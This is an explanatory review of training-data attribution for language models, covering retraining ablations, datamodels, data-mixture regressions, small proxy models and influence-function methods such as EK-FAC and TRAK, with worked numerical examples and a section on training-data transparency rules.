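# Linking training data to the capabilities of language models, and what the links reveal about model internals

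## What it means to link training data to a capability

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Programmers write the procedure by which it learns, but it gets its skills, such as translation, arithmetic and knowledge of chemistry, from the text it trains on. That text can run to trillions of words, and for most skills nobody knows which parts were responsible. The field of training-data attribution tries to estimate how much particular training examples contributed to a particular behaviour of the model. Developers want these estimates to help them choose what to train on next or find the source of a toxic or false answer.

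Here, a capability is something a model can do across many inputs, such as multi-step arithmetic. A benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a score) tests only a sample of those inputs. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) calls the score one facet of the capability and adds that accuracy near chance limits what attribution can find. For example, if a model cannot yet do arithmetic, there is little ability to trace back to its training data.

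### How a model learns, and what forms inside it

Training starts from a network whose weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, are random. In pretraining, the network takes in passages of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss measures how badly the network predicted each token, and is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. The training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process on a very large number of further batches of text.

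After pretraining, developers adjust the weights further in post-training, using much smaller collections of example conversations, judgments about which of two answers is better, and problems whose answers a program can check. Either stage may contribute to a skill. During training, the training program saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which researchers can compare to see when a skill appeared.

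Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. For example, a head at the word "she" might bring forward information about a person from the sentence before. The numbers that the layers compute for a given input are called activations. A feature is a direction or unit in those activations that responds to a recognisable concept, such as French text or an unclosed bracket. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that neurons don't match features one to one, because single neurons respond to several kinds of thing, as do attention heads. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out some computation. The paper describes three steps in mechanistic interpretability, the field that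 studies these internals: breaking the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing the hypothesis.

All three steps can succeed on a finished model without explaining why the part is there. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that most interpretability work has this gap. They give the example of neurons in image classifiers that fire for only one class of output, which once looked like promising units of explanation. Later experiments found that these neurons damage performance, and further work explained them as a leftover from early training. Anyone who studied only the final network risked building a theory around that leftover. If researchers know which text produces a component, they can predict which other models will have it and test the prediction by changing the text. Induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated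 pattern, are the mechanism that researchers have studied most in this way.

### A map from data to capabilities

The goal is to fill in a table with a row for each data source and a column for each capability, where each entry shows how much that source raises or lowers that capability. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a developer trains a small model on all the sources and measures 60% accuracy on arithmetic and 70% on factual questions. The developer then retrains the model twice, once without code and once without encyclopedias.

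| Source | Arithmetic (60% with all data) | Factual questions (70% with all data) |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 52% without it: +8 points | 69% without it: +1 point |
| Encyclopedias | 59% without them: +1 point | 50% without them: +20 points |

The table clearly shows that code supports arithmetic and encyclopedias support factual recall, but the other entries need more careful reading. The two 1-point entries may be noise, since two runs on identical data can easily differ by that much when they start from different random weights.

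The entries also don't add up to the model's whole score. The arithmetic column totals 9 points, which leaves 51 of the 60 unexplained. Sources missing from the table account for some of the gap, and overlap accounts for more. If code and school textbooks both teach long addition, dropping either one lowers the score only a little, but dropping both lowers it a lot. Coarse rows can also hide opposing effects. Half of the code might add 12 points while the other half takes away 4, and the row would still read +8. Matlin and colleagues warn about both problems and note that adding up the scores of single documents does not give the effect of the group.

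### Supporting an answer and causing it

Two groups of researchers use the word "attribution" for different things. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) called the two meanings corroborative and contributive attribution in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. Their running example is a model that answers "What is the diameter of the moon?" with "3,475 kilometers".

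Corroborative attribution looks for a source that supports a model's answer by stating it word for word, paraphrasing it or logically implying it. The source can be any document, including one that appeared after the model finished training. If a different model gave the same answer, the same sources would support it. Corroboration therefore depends only on the answer and the documents searched, and does not show how the model produced the answer.

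Contributive attribution considers only training documents. It compares the model with the one that would have resulted from training without a given document. Most methods compare the two models' loss on the original answer, but the comparison can instead use the meaning of the new answer. In that case, a document contributed if the model trained without it would reply "At least 3,000 kilometers", but not if that model would reply "3,475,000 meters", which is the original answer in different units.

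A page can state the moon's diameter correctly and still have no effect on a model's answer, because thousands of other pages state it too. Conversely, Worledge and colleagues point out that attribution methods may flag training documents whose content has nothing to do with the question. For single facts, a researcher may want to know both which sources support the answer and which training documents contributed to it. A map of capabilities has to use the second, contributive kind of attribution, because a capability such as arithmetic is not a claim that a source could support.

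### Three questions about cause

The question "What did this data do?" is still ambiguous, because the data could have been different in several ways, of which Matlin and colleagues distinguish three. Let $\theta$ be the weights of the trained model and $f$ be whatever the researcher measures, here accuracy on arithmetic.

Removal compares the model with one that never saw the data $z$:

$$f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta)$$

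Because training is partly random, the comparison should cover many runs. For code in the toy table, the difference is 52 − 60 = −8 points, which appears in the map as +8.

Reweighting keeps the data but gives it a weight of $1+\varepsilon$ in training instead of 1, and measures how fast $f$ changes as $\varepsilon$ moves away from zero:

$$\frac{\partial f(\theta_\varepsilon)}{\partial \varepsilon}\ \text{ at }\ \varepsilon = 0$$

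This is a slope. Its attraction is that influence functions, a family of gradient-based methods, can estimate it without retraining anything.

Replacement changes the whole data mixture, the list $w$ of proportions in which web text, code, books and so on enter training, to another mixture $w'$:

$$f(\theta_{w'}) - f(\theta_w)$$

The toy example shows why the effect of a small change in the code's weight can be a poor guide to the effect of removing the code. Suppose arithmetic accuracy is 52% with no code, 59% with half of the code and 60% with all of it, and that returns diminish smoothly. Removing all the code lowers accuracy by 8 points. But the second half of the code added only 1 point, so the slope at full weight is at most 2 points per unit of weight. Extending that slope to a weight of zero predicts a loss of at most 2 points, which is too small by a factor of four or more, even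 though the slope is correct for small changes.

We can't tell from either number what happens if the developer doubles the share of code. With a fixed training budget, the extra code has to replace other data. If it replaces encyclopedias, factual accuracy may drop badly, and the effect on arithmetic depends on what the lost pages contributed to it. A claim like "more code helps arithmetic" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the code replaces. Matlin and colleagues treat both the replacement data and the compute budget as part of the claim.

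Data that comes late in training has a larger influence on a model's behaviour, as Biderman and colleagues note. So a method that estimates each example's influence as if the data were reshuffled and the model retrained will give a different answer from one that estimates its influence in the actual training run. They complain that published work often confuses the two, and readers who compare scores across papers should check which one each paper reports.

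All of this concerns the effects of data in past training. Data that built a skill may add little once the model has the skill, and data that had no effect early on may become useful once the model has learned the prerequisites. Matlin and colleagues therefore define a separate quantity for decisions about future training, $\Delta_f(a \mid \theta_t, w, B_t)$, which is the change in $f$ from a data change $a$, given the checkpoint $\theta_t$, the mixture $w$ and the remaining training budget $B_t$. A developer who buys more of whatever data scored highest last time is assuming that this quantity agrees with past influence, but there is no general reason why it should.

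### Open models and closed ones

Researchers cannot remove a document from training, or estimate the effect of removing it, without knowing that it was there. Public research on attribution therefore relies on a few models whose makers release the training data along with the weights. Pythia, a suite of models from the research group EleutherAI, comes with the Pile, a public text collection. OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, comes with a series of corpora called Dolma. According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), Dolma 3 holds about 1.26 billion documents in 576 categories, and Ai2 released it together with the Olmo 3 model, its checkpoints and its evaluation tools.

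Open data allows checks that are otherwise impossible. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether models can reason about another person's mistaken belief. For OLMo 2, it could rule out the explanation that the model had seen the test items, because a search of the training data did not find them. It could also follow the skill through pretraining and each stage of post-training. Checkpoints from partway through training are also useful for predicting what a model will finally memorise. Biderman and colleagues cite a result that they do this better than smaller, fully trained models.

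Even for open models, the corpus that researchers can search is sometimes not the exact training data. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a study of what models report about themselves, counts phrases in searchable indexes of the Pile (about 383 billion tokens) and Dolma v1.7 (2.6 trillion). Pythia was trained on the Pile, but Dolma v1.7 is only a proxy for the mixture used to train OLMo 2, so the counts for OLMo 2 are approximate.

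Leading developers publish nothing comparable, although they publish more than they did at the start of 2026. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to release a summary of their training content on an official template. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported finding no such summary from any leading developer. Enforcement began on 2 August. By early December, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker maintained by AIAL, a lab at Trinity College Dublin, listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that appeared to need one but had none. The 80 include OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. The lab grades the Astra summary C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness,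 and the Opus 5 summary C and D+. The template allows more informative summaries, since the one for Apertus, an open model from the Swiss AI Initiative, gets A and A+.

The summaries are coarse. *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, a dataset compiled from them, records a size range for each type of media, a cut-off date, and yes-or-no flags for categories of source. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found in August that most providers mentioned Common Crawl, a regularly updated public archive of web pages, without giving the version they used, and that none named the websites they crawled themselves. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the summaries as a help to copyright holders and others with rights to defend, not as a resource for attribution research.

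California has required a "high-level summary" of training data since January 2026. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, describes OpenAI's summary as a list of broad types: public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from human labellers and users. xAI is challenging the law in court. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported that the company argued its appeal on 18 November and that the court had published no decision by 28 November. Voluntary disclosure declined, at least up to the end of 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of developers, put the average at 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and found that training data was among the areas where companies are most opaque.

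A flag that reads "licensed data: yes" is not enough to link any training data to a capability. Outsiders cannot tell from these documents whether a given page was in the training set or how much of the mixture was code, and the checkpoints are private. The public evidence on how data produces capabilities therefore comes largely from open models, most of them smaller and weaker than the leading closed ones. For now, only OpenAI has the materials to test whether links found in Olmo 3 would also hold in GPT-6 Astra.

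## Retraining models on altered data

The most direct way to find out how a dataset affected a model is to train another model without it and compare the two. Researchers call this an ablation. It requires no theory of how training works, because the counterfactual model exists and anyone can test it. But each question requires at least one training run, so researchers have looked for ways to answer more questions with fewer runs or less compute per run.

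### One source at a time: code

Developers often include code in the training data of models not intended for programming, because many suspect it helps with reasoning. *To Code, or Not to Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by pretraining 64 models with either 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters (weights). The cleanest comparison used six of the smaller models, each trained from scratch on 200 billion tokens. Code made up 0, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% of the training data, and ordinary text made up the rest.

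When code made up 25% of the training data, scores on natural-language reasoning were 3.4% higher in relative terms than with no code (for example, 51.7 instead of 50). The benefit persisted up to about 75% code, but the model trained only on code scored 18.3% below the text-only model. Scores on factual questions fell by 3.4% at 25% code, 31% at 75% and 86% at 100%. Programming scores rose linearly from zero as the share of code increased.

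The code in this experiment replaced pages that contained the facts, so the loss of factual knowledge doesn't mean that code itself damages knowledge. A developer who added code without removing any text might see no loss.

The effect of code also depends on when the model trains on it. The study's best-known gains, 8.2% in reasoning and 4.2% in factual knowledge over text-only training, come from a model that trained on equal parts code and text and then continued on a mixture with only 10% code. So code appears to lower factual scores in one schedule and raise them in another. At 2.8 billion parameters, models that finished on text again outperformed the model that kept the equal mixture throughout, by 6 to 7% on natural language tasks, but they did 43 to 46% worse on programming.

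Some of the smaller effects may be due to chance. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter models three times on the same data with different random seeds. On most benchmarks, the standard deviation between runs reached 2 percentage points for some datasets. The reasoning gain at 25% code is about that size, but it is averaged over several benchmarks, so it is steadier than a single score.

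### What the rest of the corpus teaches

An ablation measures what a source adds to everything else in the corpus, which may be much less than the source could teach by itself. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, show how large the difference can be. They trained models to predict the next move in chess games, but excluded every reply to check, about 7% of positions, from the loss. In these positions, one such model put about half of its probability on moves that ignored the check. Yet among the legal replies, the move it ranked first was the one actually played in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for a normally trained model and 30% for chance.

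The text this model read still included the replies to check, which might explain its success. But models trained only on games without a single check did almost as well at the first check of a new game. They had learned from ordinary chess how to judge moves, and the main thing they lacked was the rule that a check must be answered. Treating the ablation as a measure of where the whole skill came from would therefore understate or overstate the missing data's contribution, depending on the test.

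The size of the gap also depends on when researchers measure it. Marosi and Antal compared models at the same background loss, meaning the loss on everything except the skill in question. As background loss fell from 2.6 to 1.8, the gap grew by 1.39 logits (units of log odds) for models with no training on replies to check, enough to move a probability from 50% to 80%. It grew by only 0.22 logits for models that kept 30% of that training.

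In this setting, two runs are enough to predict the effect of a partial ablation. If $f$ is the fraction of the skill's training that remains, then at equal background loss

$$\text{odds}(f) = f \cdot \text{odds}(1) + (1-f)\cdot \text{odds}(0)$$

Suppose a model makes a legal reply with probability 90% (odds of 9) after full training and 50% (odds of 1) after none. The formula gives odds of 5, or 83%, after half of the training. The formula's typical error was 0.04 logits for the smallest chess models, and it also worked for a 7-billion-parameter model's knowledge of capital cities. Its errors were larger on five skills from other domains (0.26 to 0.80 logits) and on a bracket-matching task (1.7 logits).

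### Datamodels: many random subsets

Removing one source at a time gives no information about how sources combine. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, instead trained models on many random subsets of the data and then fitted a simple function that predicts the result from the list of what each subset contained. For a training set of $d$ items and a subset $S'$, the function is

$$g(S') = \theta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \theta_i \, \mathbf{1}[i \in S']$$

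where $\mathbf{1}[i \in S']$ is 1 if item $i$ is in the subset and 0 if it isn't. The coefficient $\theta_i$ is the estimated contribution of item $i$. The fit minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to exactly zero, since most training items have no visible effect on any given test.

The experiments used image classifiers, not language models. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, each on a random half of the 50,000 training photographs. This was practical because each network took only 17 seconds to train. They used the same networks to fit a separate set of coefficients for each test image. On new random subsets, the predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual results. For about half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 training photographs, chosen using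 the coefficients, was enough to make newly trained networks get the image wrong.

A small example shows what a linear fit can miss. A developer has two optional sources, A and B, and trains a model on each of the four combinations. Least squares without the penalty gives an intercept of 23.75 and coefficients of 22.5 for A and 17.5 for B.

| Sources included | Measured accuracy | Linear prediction | Measured minus predicted |
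|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | 23.75 | −3.75 |
| A | 50 | 46.25 | +3.75 |
| B | 45 | 41.25 | +3.75 |
| A and B | 60 | 63.75 | −3.75 |

The linear fit misses every case because the sources overlap. A adds 30 points when B is absent but only 15 when B is present, and its coefficient is the average of the two. The interaction is 60 − 50 − 45 + 20 = −15, and the fit misses each of the four cases by a quarter of that amount, or 3.75 points. Adding a term for the pair gives the formula $20 + 30a + 25b - 15ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are 1 if the source is present, which reproduces the table exactly. But 50,000 photographs would require about 1.25 billion such terms, one for each pair.

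### Scoring an attribution method by retraining

Retraining on random subsets can also grade attribution methods that obtain their scores in some other way. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS) for this. Take a method that assigns each training item $i$ a score $\tau_i(z)$ for its contribution to the model's output on a test example $z$. Draw $m$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$, all of the same size, and train a model on each. Then

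$$\text{LDS}(\tau, z) = \rho\Big(\big\{f(z;\theta(S_j))\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i(z)\big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big)$$

Here $f(z;\theta(S_j))$ is the measured output of the model trained on $S_j$, the sum is the output that the scores predict (up to a constant), and $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the measured and predicted outputs. A method's score is this correlation averaged over many test examples.

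Estimating the LDS takes roughly 100 to 500 retrained models, whereas fitting a good datamodel can take tens or hundreds of thousands. Gradient-based estimates such as TRAK are therefore attractive, since they require retraining many models only when they are evaluated with the LDS.

The LDS does not measure whether the predicted effects are the right size. In the table above, the predicted order (neither, B, A, both) matches the measured order, so the rank correlation is 1 even though all four predictions are wrong. (The formal definition uses subsets of equal size, but the same limitation applies.) A developer who already has A and buys B for its coefficient of 17.5 points will gain only 10 points.

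*DsDm* (2024) used datamodels to choose pretraining data for language models. It estimated how much each candidate document would help with a chosen set of tasks, then trained on the documents with the highest estimates. It claimed a twofold gain in compute efficiency over its baselines, for models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. This is an old result on small models, and the later comparison in *DataDecide* doesn't test it because none of the 25 datasets compared there was selected with datamodels.

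### Regression over mixtures

Datamodels over single documents take far too much compute for language models if every subset needs its own training run. Each of Aryabumi and colleagues' 470-million-parameter runs took 4,736 chip-hours, so 300,000 of them would take about 1.4 billion chip-hours. Treating whole sources as the items and training very small models both reduce the compute needed.

*RegMix* (2024) used small models to choose the data mixture for a much larger one. It trained 512 models, each with a million parameters, on a billion tokens apiece from random mixtures of 17 sources in the Pile. One mixture was 42% scientific papers from arXiv and 3% web text, while another was 3% arXiv and 55% web text. It then fitted a regression from the proportions to the loss on held-out text, and used it to predict the loss for a large pool of untried mixtures. The larger model was trained on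 the mixture with the lowest predicted loss.

Proportions are awkward inputs for a regression because they must add up to one. Food scientists have the same problem with recipes. Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, took a formula from that field and refitted the RegMix runs with it:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_i \beta_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} \beta_{ij}\, x_i x_j$$

where $x_i$ is the share of source $i$. The coefficient $\beta_i$ is the predicted loss of a model trained on source $i$ alone, and a negative $\beta_{ij}$ means that two sources do better together than their separate values suggest. With 17 sources there are 153 terms, and a penalty removes the weak ones.

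Several sources that looked poor on their own were useful in combination, especially with web text. This is the opposite of the overlap between A and B, and a table with one number per source would not have shown it. When Mao and Du checked the fitted formula against larger models, of up to a billion parameters, it still ranked the mixtures in roughly the right order. In a simulation, they recovered the relevant ordering with about 25% fewer runs by choosing the mixtures deliberately instead of drawing them at random.

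Data mixing laws, which Ye and colleagues introduced, use an exponential curve. They predict the loss on each kind of text $i$ from the proportions $r_j$ of all the sources:

$$L_i(r) = c_i + k_i \exp\Big(\sum_j t_{ij} r_j\Big)$$

When $k_i$ is positive, a negative $t_{ij}$ means that more of source $j$ lowers the loss on text of kind $i$. The grid of $t_{ij}$ values is therefore close to a map from datasets to capabilities, except that it uses loss on a kind of text as a proxy for a capability. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) notes that extending the prediction to larger models requires more training runs. *Chameleon* (2025) reports that Ye and colleagues' procedure requires 20 mixtures for each of four model sizes.

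It is hard to say which of these methods works best. *Chameleon*, which trains a single small model, reports better results than Ye and colleagues' mixture on books and web text in a 684-million-parameter model, and worse ones on scientific papers and code, but that mixture had been chosen for a different corpus. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes another regression, whose mixtures beat those of RegMix, Ye and colleagues' law and two other laws in all four settings it tried. New methods tend to do best in the papers that introduce them. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) examined why existing methods gave inconsistent results and found that those methods set the parameters of their assumed laws inaccurately.

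The best mixture may also change during training. *RegMix-D* (2026) lets the proportions change at five points during training, and the share of web text it arrives at differs substantially from RegMix's constant share. A source's usefulness seems to depend on what the model has already learned, as it did with code.

### Skills that make other skills easier

The regressions treat sources as parts of a mixture, but developers often want to know which skills to teach first. *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (2023) sorts training examples by skill and compares short training runs to build a graph of how the skills are linked. The graph has an arrow from summarising to question answering, for example, if a model learns question answering at least as well from a mixture of the two as from the same amount of question-answering data alone.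 During training, the method then selects more examples of the skills that the model is still bad at and of the skills with arrows leading to those skills.

The experiment gives some support to sampling by skill, but much less to the graph's arrows. In continued training on a collection of written tasks, Skill-It reached a loss of 2.158 on checking answers, against 2.297 for random sampling. Giving every skill an equal share reached 2.180. The uncertainty is about 0.06 on both this figure and Skill-It's, so the graph may have added nothing on this task. On detecting toxic language, Skill-It did slightly worse than random sampling. On describing code in words, its loss was 0.223, while ordering the skills from easy to hard reached 0.126.

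### Small models as stand-ins

All of these methods use small models, usually called proxy models, to predict how a large one would behave. RegMix, for example, assumes that the ranking of mixtures stays largely the same as models grow, which *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) calls rank invariance. Tests of this assumption in the RegMix paper used models of up to a billion parameters, but only mixtures of the same 17 sources. Earlier suites of models built for comparing datasets covered at most six datasets.

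Magnusson and colleagues ran a much broader test for *DataDecide*, using about 820,000 hours on H100 processors. They trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, in 14 sizes from 4 million to a billion parameters. Some of the datasets left out a single source, such as Dolma without code or without Reddit. For each of the 300 possible pairs of datasets, they used small models' scores to predict which dataset would produce better billion-parameter models, judged by average performance on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Predictions from models with 150 million parameters were right for about 80% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the number of training tokens grew in proportion to model size, training a 150-million-parameter model took about 2% of the compute needed for a billion-parameter one.

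Eighty per cent accuracy is good for the compute used, but it leaves around 60 pairs ranked wrongly. Rankings at one size cannot be used to predict when one dataset will overtake another as models grow. Magnusson and colleagues often saw such crossovers, though some may have been noise. None of the eight methods they tried for fitting a curve through several sizes gave better decisions for the same compute, although curve fitting should help in principle.

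The accuracy of these predictions also varied widely between tasks. Small runs predicted the winner on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with a hundred-thousandth of the large runs' compute. They were almost useless on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Small models fail nearly every programming problem, so their scores were all near zero and gave little basis for prediction. When the researchers instead measured the probability that a small model gave to the correct answer, about 80% of the programming decisions were right. The same change did not help on two mathematics benchmarks. Small models may therefore show how training data affects some capabilities but not others.

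Even at a single model size, which dataset produces the better model can depend on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on a web dataset and on a version of it with more of the repeated text removed. The original dataset gave lower loss and better benchmark scores. With a slightly higher learning rate, the version with less repetition did better on both.

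One step of training shows how this can happen. If the learning rate is $\eta$ and a dataset's training loss is $\ell$, the loss on held-out text changes by approximately

$$\Delta \ell_{\text{val}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla \ell_{\text{val}} \cdot \nabla \ell + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, \nabla \ell^{\top} H\, \nabla \ell$$

The term in $\eta$ measures how well the dataset's gradient lines up with the gradient on the held-out text. The term in $\eta^2$ depends on curvature, through the matrix $H$ of second derivatives, and grows faster as steps get longer. Suppose the change in held-out loss is $-3\eta + 2\eta^2$ for one dataset and $-2\eta + 0.5\eta^2$ for another. At $\eta = 0.1$ the changes are −0.28 and −0.195, so the first dataset, whose gradient is better aligned, lowers the loss more. At $\eta = 1$ they are −1 and −1.5, so the second dataset lowers it more.

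Wang and colleagues propose training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, so that alignment determines the ranking. They tested this on 23 datasets and tuned the large models' training settings separately for each one, as a development team would. The rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75 at normal learning rates, but above 0.92 for all three families of small models at low ones. Wang and colleagues also object that *DataDecide* used the same settings for every dataset at a given model size, so its 80% may not apply to large models that developers have tuned.

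Their evidence covers only models of up to a billion parameters that see each text once during training. When text is repeated, the best number of passes for a small model can be wrong for a larger one. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a 35-million-parameter model did better with 36 passes over a set of Wikipedia-derived text than with 24. At 80 million parameters, 24 passes gave a loss 0.139 lower than 36 did. The larger model is little more than twice the size of the smaller one. Measuring the smaller model more precisely would not have revealed the reversal, because the error comes from what changes between the two sizes.

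Other predictions have held over much larger gaps in model size. Marosi and Antal used models of 60 million to a billion parameters to predict how far withholding data would delay six skills in a 7-billion-parameter model. They measured the delay as a shift in the background loss at which a skill appears, and their mean error was 0.058. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law* reports that its mixtures gave better benchmark scores than rival methods' mixtures in models with up to 55 billion parameters, of which 1.2 billion are active at a time. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) argues that experiments on small models alone cannot establish whether a prediction will hold at larger scale, which means developers need at least a few larger runs.

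## Estimating influence from gradients

Influence functions use calculus to estimate how a training example affects a model, without repeatedly retraining it. They estimate how quickly the model's output changes as the example's weight in training changes, and researchers extrapolate from that rate to estimate the effect of removing the example. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

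### From one example to a change in the loss

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, start from a model whose training has found the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise the average loss over $N$ examples:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i, \theta)$$

At the minimum the gradient of $J$ is zero, because otherwise a small step would lower the loss further. Now give the example $z_m$ a weight of $1+\varepsilon$ instead of 1. The minimum moves to $\theta(\varepsilon)$, where the gradient of the new total is zero:

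$$\nabla J(\theta(\varepsilon)) + \frac{\varepsilon}{N} \nabla L(z_m, \theta(\varepsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiating this equation with respect to $\varepsilon$, at $\varepsilon = 0$, shows how fast the parameters move. The first term becomes $H\, d\theta/d\varepsilon$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$. The second becomes $\nabla L(z_m, \theta^*)/N$. Solving for the movement gives

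$$\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -\frac{1}{N} H^{-1} \nabla L(z_m, \theta^*)$$

Let $f$ again be the researcher's measurement, such as the loss on a test question. Multiplying the movement of the parameters by the gradient of $f$ gives the change in $f$:

$$\frac{df}{d\varepsilon} = -\frac{1}{N} \nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z_m, \theta^*)$$

The gradient $\nabla L(z_m)$ describes how the example pushes on the parameters, and the inverse Hessian converts that push into a movement. The parameters hardly move in directions where the average loss curves steeply, because even a small move there makes the model worse on the other examples. The same push moves them much further in a flat direction. The gradient $\nabla f$ then converts the movement into a change in the measurement, and the factor $1/N$ appears because the example is one of $N$.

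Removing the example means setting $\varepsilon = -1$, which flips the sign:

$$f(\theta_{-m}) - f(\theta^*) \approx \frac{1}{N} \nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z_m, \theta^*)$$

### A case with one parameter

Suppose the data are 1, 2 and 6, and the loss on each is half the squared distance between it and $\theta$. The mean, 3, minimises the average loss. The test loss is half the squared distance between $\theta$ and 2, so it starts at 0.5. To estimate the effect of removing the 6, the formula needs three numbers:

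- the gradient of the loss on the 6, which is 3 − 6 = −3;
- the Hessian, which is 1, because each example's loss has a second derivative of 1;
- the gradient of the test loss, which is 3 − 2 = 1.

The estimated change in the parameter is ⅓ × 1 × (−3) = −1, and the estimated change in the test loss is 1 × (−1) = −1.

Retraining gives a different result. The parameter becomes 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2, which is a change of −1.5. The test loss falls by 0.375 to half of 0.5², or 0.125.

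The formula underestimates how far the parameter moves because it uses the old curvature, even though removing the 6 also removes a third of the total curvature. It overestimates how much the loss falls because it extends the slope at 3 in a straight line, while the actual loss reaches its minimum at 2 and then rises. The formula predicts a final loss of −0.5, but a squared distance cannot be negative.

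Both errors nearly vanish when the example is a small part of the data. With a thousand copies each of 1, 2 and 6, removing a single 6 changes the test loss by −0.0009998, and the formula predicts −0.001. The same method may therefore be accurate for one document in a large corpus but fail to predict the effect of removing a whole source.

### Making the formula work for neural networks

The derivation assumes that training reached a single best set of parameters. Training a neural network usually stops before that point, and many settings of the parameters fit the data equally well. The loss then has zero or negative curvature in some directions, so the inverse Hessian either doesn't exist or can't be trusted.

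*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) replaces $H$ with $G + \lambda I$. The Gauss-Newton Hessian $G$ approximates the curvature by treating the network's outputs as linear in its parameters, so the approximate curvature is never negative. The damping term $\lambda$ adds a little curvature in every direction. Without damping, a direction with curvature 0.001 would multiply a push by 1,000, but with $\lambda = 0.1$ it multiplies it by only about 10.

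The substitution also means that the score now estimates the effect of training on the extra example with a penalty for moving far from the current parameters and outputs. Grosse and colleagues therefore expect their scores to miss events that reorganise the network during training, such as the formation of complex circuits.

The other obstacle is the size of the Hessian. For a model with a billion parameters, it has a billion billion entries, so nobody can store it, let alone invert it. Older methods approximate the product $H^{-1}\nabla f$ iteratively, often over thousands of steps that each take at least as much computation as a gradient, and they start again for every new question.

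EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) instead fits a simplified curvature matrix once per model. It treats the layers as independent. Within a layer, the gradient for a connection at one token is the activation entering it multiplied by the gradient at its output. EK-FAC assumes these two quantities vary independently, which lets it approximate the layer's curvature with two small matrices. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 16,000 outputs, the full matrix would have about 4 quadrillion entries, while the two small ones have 16 million and 256 million.

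The eigenvectors of the small matrices provide a set of axes for the layer. EK-FAC measures how much the gradients vary along each axis, which corrects some of the error from assuming independence. Inverting the matrix then only requires adding the damping to each axis's measurement and dividing by the result.

Even with EK-FAC, computing gradients for a whole training corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining, and a naive search would repeat that for every query (the prompt and completion under study). Grosse and colleagues compressed the query gradients so that hundreds fit in memory, and compared each training gradient with all of them at once. They also tried using word overlap to pick 10,000 candidates per query, though this filter can miss text that is related in meaning but shares few words with the query.

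### Compressing the gradients

TRAK, the method that Park and colleagues introduced alongside the LDS, compresses the training gradients instead. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to turn millions or billions of numbers into perhaps a few thousand. Random projections of this kind roughly preserve the dot products between gradients, which are what the influence formula needs. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) writes the score as

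$$\tau(z) = \phi(z)^{\top} (\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1} \Phi^{\top} Q$$

Here $\phi(z)$ is the compressed gradient of the test example, and each row of $\Phi$ is the compressed gradient of one training example. The small matrix $\Phi^{\top}\Phi$ replaces the Hessian. $Q$ gives less weight to training examples that the model predicts confidently. TRAK can average the results over several trained models or checkpoints to reduce noise.

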